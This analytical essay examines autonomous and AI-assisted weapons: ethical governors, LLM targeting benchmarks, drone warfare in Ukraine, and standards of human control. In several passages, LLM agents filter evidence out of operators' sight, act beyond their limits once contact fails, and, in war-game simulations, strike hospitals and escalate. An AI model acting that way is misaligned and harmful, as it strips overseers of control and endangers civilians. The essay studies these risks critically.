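The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to give armoured vehicle crews a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. A gunner with such a list will naturally ask which object to attack first, and may never consider whether to attack any of them. Schwarz fears that people who work this way long enough will stop finding killing morally troubling.

Armies reduced people to map references long before they had computers, and the same question arises for a gunner who receives a list typed by a staff officer. Schwarz would reply that an operator usually knows something about a human commander's background and prejudices, and so has some idea when to challenge an order. That is true in a small unit, but less so for a crew that receives coordinates from a distant headquarters. There is also little direct evidence that these systems change people's moral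 outlook over the years. Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot most of the time but were still more reluctant to condemn a civilian than to spare an enemy, though they spent only 12 rounds with it.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will leave the operator even less to decide. Such an agent can plan a task, operate other software and sensors, and revise its plan as results come in. That makes it useful for *data fusion*, or combining reports from many sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, a prominent battle-management system, relies on such agents. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

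In one of her examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. With older software, someone would have had to program that goal in advance. An agent can work out the steps itself, and might find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

The same abilities transfer some decisions from people to the agent. Davidovic calls the important ones *initiative* and *interpretation*. The agent decides which reports to rely on, whether to send another drone for a closer look, and when to consult a human. It breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals, which together may not match what the commander meant. It also keeps a memory of earlier missions. If tree shade altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last time, the agent might accept a less certain match this time without asking anyone. An operator who doesn't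 know about the earlier mission would find it hard to tell whether this was a clever inference or a mistake.

Davidovic thinks human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why the force struck this target and not another. Defenders of such systems can say that a human still makes the final decision, but in Davidovic's view, approving evidence selected by an agent does not meet this standard. Davidovic compares the human to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but is not told about a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the officer left out.

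She gives similar answers to two other defences. One is that people design and test the agent, but their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike. The other is that people could monitor the agent as it works, but it takes so many steps so quickly that they would need another AI system to follow it.

The prosecutor comparison is good, but it also applies to wars without AI. In Uruzgan, the ground commander relied on evidence that other people had filtered, so by Davidovic's standard his judgement may not have counted for much either. But he could at least have called the analysts watching the video and asked what they had seen. An operator can question a language model too, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

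Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. But she considers a ban unrealistic and warns that insisting on a human signature could distract governments from better testing and other safeguards.

Her argument is strongest when the operator sees only what the agent has selected. An operator who can open the original video, and has time to watch it, can still judge independently, much as the West Point cadets could look at the plane again. But spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, and armies want the agents in large part to save that time.

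## Could a machine follow the rules better than a person?

Taking half an hour of an operator's time is worthwhile only if the operator judges better than the software would alone. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (Arkin, 2009) argues that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. The US Army gave Arkin $300,000 over three years to work on the idea, according to Communications of the ACM.

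A robot doesn't feel fear, fatigue, or anger at a friend's death, and it doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may have to shoot before knowing what is there, but a robot can wait to find out because waiting risks only the robot. Arkin asks only that the robot do better than the average soldier, and the Army's survey of misconduct in Iraq convinced him that this was achievable.

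A machine's lack of fear for its own safety is a better argument against sending infantry than against having an operator, because a Reaper crew is in no danger either. The people who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car around Kabul misjudged him because they had already made up their minds about him, and software may make the same mistake. *Crimes of dispassion* is also more pessimistic about removing emotion, and cites the fear of Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that more dispassionate killing would mean more violence.

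### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposed safeguard takes its name from the governor that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is in the permitted zone" or "there is a hospital nearby". An identification counts only if the robot's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
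3. It retrieves the constraints. Those from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement change with each mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches for a weapon and release point that would keep civilian harm acceptable, given the target's importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
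7. It allows the attack, or reports which constraint prevented it.

Each constraint is a short piece of logic. For example, if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark, the attack is forbidden. Arkin told Robohub that the logic needn't be deep, because many of the rules are so explicit.

The fifth step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that it doesn't require. The number of people this spares depends on the orders. One simulation used the order "enemy convoys must be engaged", and an equally broad order about enemy soldiers would have led the machine to kill the man in the bath.

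In the first of two simulated missions, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of stopping the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire had a 20% chance and endangered them within 20 feet. Firing all four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance of success if the shots were independent. A commander might well accept those odds to spare the taxi. The governor never compared the bomb with four Hellfires, because it starts with the most effective weapon and tries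 a smaller one only if the expected harm is unacceptable. A programmer could easily fix this once someone noticed it.

The whole design also depends on robots being able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, which Arkin and colleagues call a major assumption.

### Sparing the operator

Erich Riesen argues on the Blog of the APA that even if an autonomous weapon obeyed the law only as well as the average drone with an operator, an army should use it, because fewer people would have to live with having killed. He starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend drones, that an army fighting a just war shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this to psychological and moral risk.

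Riesen imagines a strike that would kill three important targets and three civilians. A commander could decide alone, or a panel of 11 people could vote. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because he thinks guilt resembles pain, and it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one each. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers and regulators.

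The prospect of blame makes people careful. Riesen accepts that a drone pilot with less responsibility might behave worse, but replies that a machine's behaviour wouldn't change. However, the engineers who decide when the machine is safe enough might also be less careful if they had less responsibility.

Riesen also points out that a robot can take risks to avoid killing. John Canning, an engineer, hoped to build a machine that would target weapons instead of people, so that it would disarm a villager who kept a rifle for protection instead of killing him. As Riesen acknowledges, a remotely piloted robot could do this too, so this advantage is no reason to remove the operator. He concludes only that governments should keep developing these weapons and not ban them now.

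The philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, but concedes that nobody can write a rule for every situation. He wants to add machine learning so that a weapon would learn moral habits from examples, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a weapon could not explain its choices or behave predictably. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often invent their explanations afterwards.

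People have faults too, but these vary from person to person. If one pilot has learned to see every man with a shovel as someone planting a bomb, the next crew may not make the same mistake. A flaw in a weapon's software would be present in every weapon that ran it.

### One easy rule and two hard ones

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, distinguishes *automated* systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous data, from *autonomous* ones, which have to make decisions under uncertainty. Following rules of engagement involves both kinds of task.

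A no-strike zone is easy to encode. The machine needs the zone's boundary, the aim point, the weapon's damage radius and the distance by which it might miss. It blocks the attack if

distance to the boundary < damage radius + possible miss.

If a weapon has a damage radius of 500 feet and could miss by 50 feet, a machine would reject any aim point within 550 feet of a hospital. It would apply the rule as strictly on the fifth night without a break as on the first, and is very likely better than a person at this kind of consistency.

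A robot that follows the rules still needs a correct list of protected places. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military found that the crew had taken off in a hurry, without the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital. Howard says that a robot of Arkin's design would not have fired, but without that data its governor would have found no prohibition, unless its designers had made it refuse to fire until someone loaded the list.

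Hostile intent is much harder. A programmer could define it as holding a weapon, aiming it at friendly troops and ignoring a warning. That covers the man on the roof who aims his rifle at a patrol, but not a man who walks towards a checkpoint with his hands in his pockets and may not have heard the warning or understood the language. Judging his intent would require knowing what he was carrying, what he had understood and what he meant to do, and a camera can supply only some of this.

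Somebody must also choose how certain the machine has to be before it fires. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 people in a district are about to attack. A machine that classifies 95% of attackers and 95% of harmless people correctly would flag 19 attackers and 99 harmless people, so 84% of those it flagged would be harmless. A person with the same error rates would do no better. Either could take a second look, but somebody must decide whether to fire first and risk killing harmless people, or wait and risk letting attackers kill others.

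Judging proportionality requires estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and a way to compare them. Arkin's governor uses a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm. At the highest level of importance, even high civilian harm is acceptable. These entries were only examples, but someone would have to choose the entries for a real table.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to calculate the balance instead. They assume that somebody has already solved the problem of measuring ethical attributes such as proportionality. They then score two kinds of situation in which an army might use an autonomous weapon, with higher scores favouring its use:

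| | Protecting one's own force | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Situation 2 | 8 | 10 |

If protecting the force has weight *w* and proportionality has weight 1 − *w*, Situation 1 scores 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and Situation 2 scores 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*). Situation 1 scores higher whenever *w* is above 6/13, or about 46%. The three methods that Akay and colleagues test give *w* values of 54%, 50% and 7%, so Situation 1 scores higher under the first two and Situation 2 scores higher under the third, which includes an expert's prior opinion.

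Their methods derive the weights from how much each score varies. They write that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less. This makes some sense for choosing between options, since a harm they all share doesn't help to separate them, but it makes no sense for deciding whether to attack at all, because a high death toll under every plan is a strong reason to reject them all.

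David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is more hopeful in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program an autonomous weapon to obey the law in ground combat. By June 2026 he had changed his mind. He describes an operator's questions about civilian casualties, confidence and time as "weighted trade-offs between competing values", and thinks a machine could apply weights a commander had chosen.

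Omand is right that this would leave a better record than a decision made in three seconds under fire. Investigators could read how many civilian deaths a commander had been willing to accept to destroy a rocket launcher. But the law has never set such a rate. The legal test is whether harm is "excessive", and *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, points out that the law's drafters had human capacities and limits in mind. A machine that perfectly follows a commander's number may still act unlawfully if the number is wrong.

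### What recent tests found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to find out whether anyone can measure this kind of performance. It announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme, which aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it (DARPA, 2024). The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The University of New South Wales holds one of the contracts and shares the work with a team at Arizona State University (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025).

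DARPA also funded the test described in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), and Kitware, one of the ASIMOV contractors, took part. A simulated quadcopter searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 versions of a scene, with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. It was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenes, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

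The drone's conditions for engaging a target covered only its confidence in the identification. It may therefore have failed because nobody had given it a rule about bystanders, which an ethical governor could supply. The failure still shows that a machine can correctly recognise a civilian and take no account of her.

REBAR's score for a run can rise when the machine does worse, because the score is the difficulty of the easiest item the machine passed. In a worked example, a machine that passes items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest item, its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 66%, so the two figures need to be read together.

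Armies are considering language models as advisers to commanders. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored 81.1%. The models were better at spotting signs of hostile intent than at applying proportionality under uncertainty, and even strong ones did worse on questions of moral reasoning.

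Knowing the rule is only part of the task. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the legal rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that harder question in *WARBENCH*. In January and February 2026, they asked nine models for a plan in each of 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas about human shields and military targets beside protected buildings.

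| Model | Complied with the law of war | Quality of decisions in open country (0 to 1) | Quality of decisions in cities (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
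| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop. A drone that loses its radio link can use only the software it carries, so their results may matter more for weapons than Claude's do. When Li and colleagues compressed these models to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and a decision still took 17 to 20 seconds.

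Most violations came from failing to notice that a legal limit applied. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. Three language models graded the answers against checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the nine being tested, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable.

In each run of a simulated 14-turn crisis in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), copies of one language model played six countries and chose targets from a menu that included air bases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps. Across 30 runs per model, Llama-3.1 struck at least one civilian site in about two-thirds of runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth.

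The models also became less restrained. The average expected civilian toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a bridge, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Arkin explains soldiers' cruelty by their anger over dead friends. Language models have no such anger, so something else must explain the increase, perhaps a pattern of escalation learned from human writing about war.

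These models played the role of governments without being trained for it, and Drinkall doesn't claim that military versions would behave the same way. The models' makers have since released stronger ones, which may well do better.

### Open sea and crowded streets

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. He rejects them for close combat among civilians. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers work out which by reading intentions and social cues, while a computer only compares patterns. He calls this limit structural, meaning that more data and computing power won't remove it.

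The WARBENCH results give him some support, since every model scored lower in cities than in open country. But the better models lost less. The three small models lost 59–67% of their score, the next three about 25%, and the best three 15–19%. If the barrier were permanent, the loss would probably not shrink as models improve. However, the scenarios were written descriptions, and a model that reasons well about a paragraph may fail to make sense of a real, smoky street.

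Some of the difficulty is technical, such as telling a broom from a rifle through dust, and machines will probably keep improving at it. Other difficulties affect people just as much. If the video doesn't show what the crouching child is doing, an operator in Nevada can't tell either, but may feel more certain. Better technology and more data can't settle how much risk to the child is acceptable to protect a patrol, because that isn't a question of fact.

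Ramos also draws the boundary in slightly the wrong place. The Vincennes shot down an airliner in open sky over the sea. An environment is safe for a machine when civilians are absent or its sensors can reliably tell them apart from military targets, and operating in the air or at sea guarantees neither condition.

### A fair comparison

Each side tends to compare the other's worst case with its own ideal. Arkin compares exhausted soldiers in Iraq with a robot that identifies targets accurately, while Ramos compares current software with a soldier who judges a street scene correctly, although Ramos himself once misjudged a target.

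Riesen's standard, the average drone with an operator, is more relevant to semi-autonomous weapons than Arkin's average soldier. A fair test would give an operator, a machine and the two together the same video, rules and time limit. It would also include bad records, jammed links and enemies who try to deceive them. The language-model tests mostly compare models with one another, which cannot show whether any of them would do better than a drone crew.

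The result would also depend on what the testers counted. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a single simple measure. A machine could wrongly attack civilians in a smaller share of its strikes than a human crew and still do so more often, if it made more strikes possible. If the machine wrongly attacks civilians in 5% of 1,000 strikes and the crew does so in 10% of 200, the machine makes 50 wrongful attacks and the crew makes 20.

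Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, discusses teams that combine a machine's precision with a person's awareness of the situation. Suppose that in 100 scenes with only civilians present, the operator would attack in ten and the machine in five. If an attack needs both to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, they would attack in about one scene in 200. If the operator also makes the machine's five mistakes, they would still attack in five of the 100. Requiring agreement can also make the team miss more lawful targets. If each would attack 90 of 100 lawful targets, together they might attack only 81.

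The order in which the operator and the machine assess a strike probably matters a great deal. An operator who sees the machine's recommendation first may adopt it. If the operator chooses first and the machine can only object, it cannot steer that choice, but it can still flag a no-strike zone that a tired operator has forgotten. Arkin's governor could do this on a semi-autonomous weapon today, at least for the easy rules. REBAR's simulator would be a reasonable place to test the arrangement, with real drone crews flying the same 215 scenes, first alone and then with software that can only object.

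## Can the human judgement be made in advance?

If the operator chooses the target and the software can only object, the operator needs a view of the target and time to choose. Drone crews in Ukraine often lack both. CSIS regards dependence on a radio link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If jamming, hills or distance cut the link, most of them drift off course or crash. A person also can't approve each shot at a missile that arrives in seconds, or personally direct hundreds of drones at once.

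One reply is that a person can make the judgement before launch. A commander can set the type of target, the area and the time limit, and the weapon works within those limits. Whether this adequately replaces an operator depends on how much can change between the commander's decision and the strike.

### After the link breaks

Small drones tend to lose their link to the pilot at the end of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. They are flying low by then, so buildings and hills block the signal, and many vehicles carry their own jammers. Designers have therefore automated the last few hundred metres of the flight.

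NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew it by hand, found a moving car on his monitor and selected it. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone's computer kept it on course for the car. The computer can take over for the last 500 metres.

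This takes little computing power. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, compares the hardware to a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. Ukrainian forces increasingly use drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

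The weapon is still semi-autonomous, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. If the video link has failed, the pilot won't see a child step out from behind the car. If only the control signal has failed, the pilot will see the child and be unable to do anything.

Some drones on both sides avoid the problem by trailing a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. But the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

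### Guns that fire by themselves

Defensive weapons often have even less time. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has an effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that last stretch to the ship in five seconds.

In automatic mode, Phalanx's radar searches for objects, and its computer checks whether each one is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits and whether its path could hit the ship. If so, the gun turns and fires, and the radar follows both the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct the aim. The system does not check whether the object is friendly.

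Patriot missile batteries do something similar at longer range. The computer classifies objects by features such as speed, height and flight path, and ranks them by threat. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

People make the moral judgement before the missile appears, when they set the limits and switch on the automatic mode. This is usually reasonable because an object flying just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres a second is very unlikely to be civilian, and failing to shoot it down could kill much of the crew.

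The judgement can still be wrong. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American attack plane that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early. As the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also showed, the safety of an automatic defence depends on somebody knowing which other aircraft are in the area.

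### One operator and hundreds of drones

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. An army would gain a great deal if it could shrink the team of three to six people behind each first-person-view strike.

Suppose 200 drones search a stretch of front and each finds one possible target over 20 minutes. At ten targets a minute, a single operator would have six seconds for each, which is hardly enough to look at the picture. Five operators splitting the work would have 30 seconds per target. Flying all 200 drones by hand would take between 600 and 1,200 people, at three to six per drone.

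Most of the reduction in crew therefore comes from automating the flying and searching. Automating the choice of target as well would free up only the last five people. A shortage of crews is a good reason to let software fly the drones but a weak reason to let it decide whom to attack.

Jamming is harder to overcome, because each drone must still send a picture to one of the five operators and receive an answer. Thirty seconds may also be too short for a difficult case, and an army that wanted two minutes per target would need 20 operators.

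### Ukraine and Russia in late 2026

Weapons in Ukraine now routinely home in on targets that a pilot has chosen. Weapons that find their own targets have killed people too, but apparently not yet on a large scale.

The earliest reported case is a one-off Ukrainian test described by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He said quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The test was reported in June 2026, but Toggweiler writes in *Ukraine* that it took place two years earlier and also destroyed a lorry. The account comes from a manufacturer, and the crews inferred what had happened from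 the bodies. Nobody has said how the quadcopters' choices compared with a pilot's.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts think it was autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the station and attack a type of object there, probably propane tanks.

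The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

Whether the drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, a person had selected it and the drone only chose where to hit it, but if it was a particular tank there, the drone selected it. Either way, somebody had decided in advance on a place and a type of object. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of the station. If there was none, the worst moral mistake was a person's decision, before the drone took off, to attack the station.

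Russia's V2U is supposed to go further. In September 2026, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelenskyy, said that the V2U and a new version of the Molniya were autonomous and that Ukraine did not yet use such technology on a large scale. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, also reports him as saying that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. If that is the test, a V2U might attack the armed herder on the motorcycle.

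Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said in August that his forces were increasingly using drones that find and hit targets themselves. He was also discussing interceptors, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), so some of these drones may target other drones rather than people.

Ukrainian officials say that people still decide when to use lethal force, though developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, 2026). Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Ukrainian and Russian armies both claim to keep a commander in charge of the software that matches targets to weapons. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, said it was impossible to find out how true that was (Al Jazeera,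 republished by Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026).

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years. Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly in September that AI might be making battlefield decisions as early as next year, according to ZN.ua's *Зеленський*.

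Technology is probably not the main remaining obstacle. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that cheap hardware can already search an area, classify objects and attack them without an operator's approval. Russia has a strong reason to want this capability. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of radio relays, its long-range drones can reliably hit only targets whose coordinates it already knows, so hitting moving targets requires a drone that can search for them itself.

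They add that even a 25% error rate would matter little to an attacker with enough drones. This is true for the army, which wastes only 25 cheap drones if 25 out of 100 hit the wrong target, but some of those targets may have been civilian buses.

### Command instead of control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under *meaningful human control*, in which a person has the understanding, time and authority to shape or stop the use of force. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this is the wrong requirement, because constant supervision needs a communications link that the enemy can attack and gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines useful.

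Hepworth and colleagues would treat the machine more like a junior officer. Western armies already practise *mission command*, an approach with Prussian origins in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and desired result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Under meaningful human command, the commander would give a machine the same kind of order. They say this also keeps responsibility with the commander, where armies already put it.

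The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who modelled her version on the directives in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. A commander would say in advance what a weapon may do when nobody can contact it. The comparison is helpful, but patients are making decisions about their own lives, while a commander would be making them about other people's.

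Hepworth and colleagues' only worked example is a rescue. In their fictional story, an unmanned ground vehicle must take a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander chooses among three routes:

1. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle.
2. Another runs partly under trees, but debris may block it.
3. The best hidden is steep and slow, and might exhaust the vehicle's battery.

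The commander picks the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back if its risk of detection rises above a set level, or if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once contact returns.

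Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. For an ambulance they are probably right, because waiting by the fallen tree could kill the patient. But suppose the machine is a loitering munition with orders to destroy a rocket launcher and to ask before striking within 200 metres of a house. The launcher drives into a village and the link fails. If the munition applies the same reasoning, it will attack, because destroying the launcher was the purpose of the mission. The strike could kill people in nearby houses, and the commander's approval afterwards would not undo that.

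A weapon that loses contact should therefore get less freedom, whereas the vehicle in the story gets more. If the weapon reaches a limit and cannot contact a human, it should hold fire. This will sometimes let a launcher escape and fire at somebody, but a commander who set limits in advance has judged only the cases inside them.

Human subordinates also know much that their orders leave out. A lieutenant ordered to keep a road open does not need to be told not to shoot the refugees blocking it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander and a machine cannot trust each other as soldiers do, and rely instead on training, testing and certification to give the commander confidence in the machine. That confidence extends only to situations that resemble the tests.

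### How long does the judgement last?

A judgement made in advance relies on what somebody knew when they last looked. Suppose a drone loses its link 400 metres from a parked tank and flies on at 20 metres a second. It strikes 20 seconds later. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 30 metres. If a munition loiters for 30 minutes, the same person can walk 2.7 kilometres.

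| Time since anyone looked | Walker, at 1.5 metres a second | Car, at 15 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30 metres | 300 metres |
| 5 minutes | 450 metres | 4.5 kilometres |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 kilometres | 27 kilometres |

If the explosion endangers people within 10 metres, the pilot of the homing drone needs to know that nobody on foot is within 40 metres of the tank when the link breaks. A single camera image can often show this. For the loitering munition, the commander would have to account for everyone within about 2.7 kilometres of wherever it strikes, an area of roughly 23 square kilometres. No one can do that in a town, though it may be possible at sea or in a desert.

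Cars are a problem even for the homing drone. If a busy road is within 300 metres, the pilot cannot be sure that the area will still be clear.

The problem depends on how long the facts about a target stay true, as well as on distance. A tank will still be a lawful target in half an hour, even if its crew jumps out. A soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in two seconds, after which it is a crime to attack him. A person's legal status can therefore change faster than anyone can walk into the blast area.

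Judgement in advance works well for incoming missiles, if someone tracks friendly and civilian aircraft and can switch the system off. It also works for a marked tank when the link fails in the last few seconds and the pilot has just seen that the surroundings are clear. It does not work for people in a town, because a commander cannot know beforehand who will be there, and the machine would have to decide who was a fighter and who had surrendered.

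A search for tanks along an empty stretch of front is a harder case. Tanks are fairly distinctive, and limiting the search to a small area and a short time could keep the risk low. But villagers sometimes stay near the front, and both armies in Ukraine use similar Soviet-designed tanks. The commander would need recent surveillance of the whole area, and the permission should expire when that surveillance goes out of date.

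### If the enemy does it first

Ukraine cannot wait for philosophers to agree, and the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media titled an article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* If Russian drones can attack through jamming and Ukrainian ones can't, more Ukrainian soldiers will die, and Russia may capture towns whose people will then live under occupation. Restraint can also lead to civilian deaths. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns something from every attack.

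However, an army's duties to civilians do not depend on how the enemy behaves. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisal attacks on civilians. Under the contract theory that Skerker and colleagues defend, soldiers who send machines to kill might lose some of their own claim to better treatment, but a civilian waiting for a bus in a Russian-held town has made no contract.

Both sides can also cite the enemy's conduct to justify their own weapons. Each new Ukrainian system gives Russia a reason to build another, and vice versa. McAuliffe worries that such incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing non-combatants.

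The enemy's use of autonomy can justify a response to the particular threat it creates. Jammers can't stop drones that have no radio link, so Ukraine needs other ways to bring them down. An automatic interceptor that attacks only drones endangers few people apart from those under the debris. A drone that homes in on a target its pilot has chosen also overcomes enemy jamming, and neither this nor the interceptor requires a machine that searches a town for people to kill.

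An enemy's advantage may also increase the military value of an autonomous attack, and proportionality takes that value into account. Ukraine might therefore be justified in accepting somewhat more risk to civilians to destroy a launch site for autonomous drones than to destroy an ordinary supply dump. Its weapons would still have to be able to tell the launch site from a farm. CSIS recommends starting with experiments in training and exercises, which would let an army test whether its weapons can do this before using them near civilians.

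## What must an operator have for control to be real, and do current rules secure it?

An army can meet almost any requirement for a human operator by having someone press a button. In the valley road example, the operator had ten seconds and a blurred picture. She pressed the button, but her involvement did little to protect the farmer and his daughter. Anyone who wants real control has to specify what else the operator needs.

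### Three standards

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks human control of weapons in five levels:

1. A person considers the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

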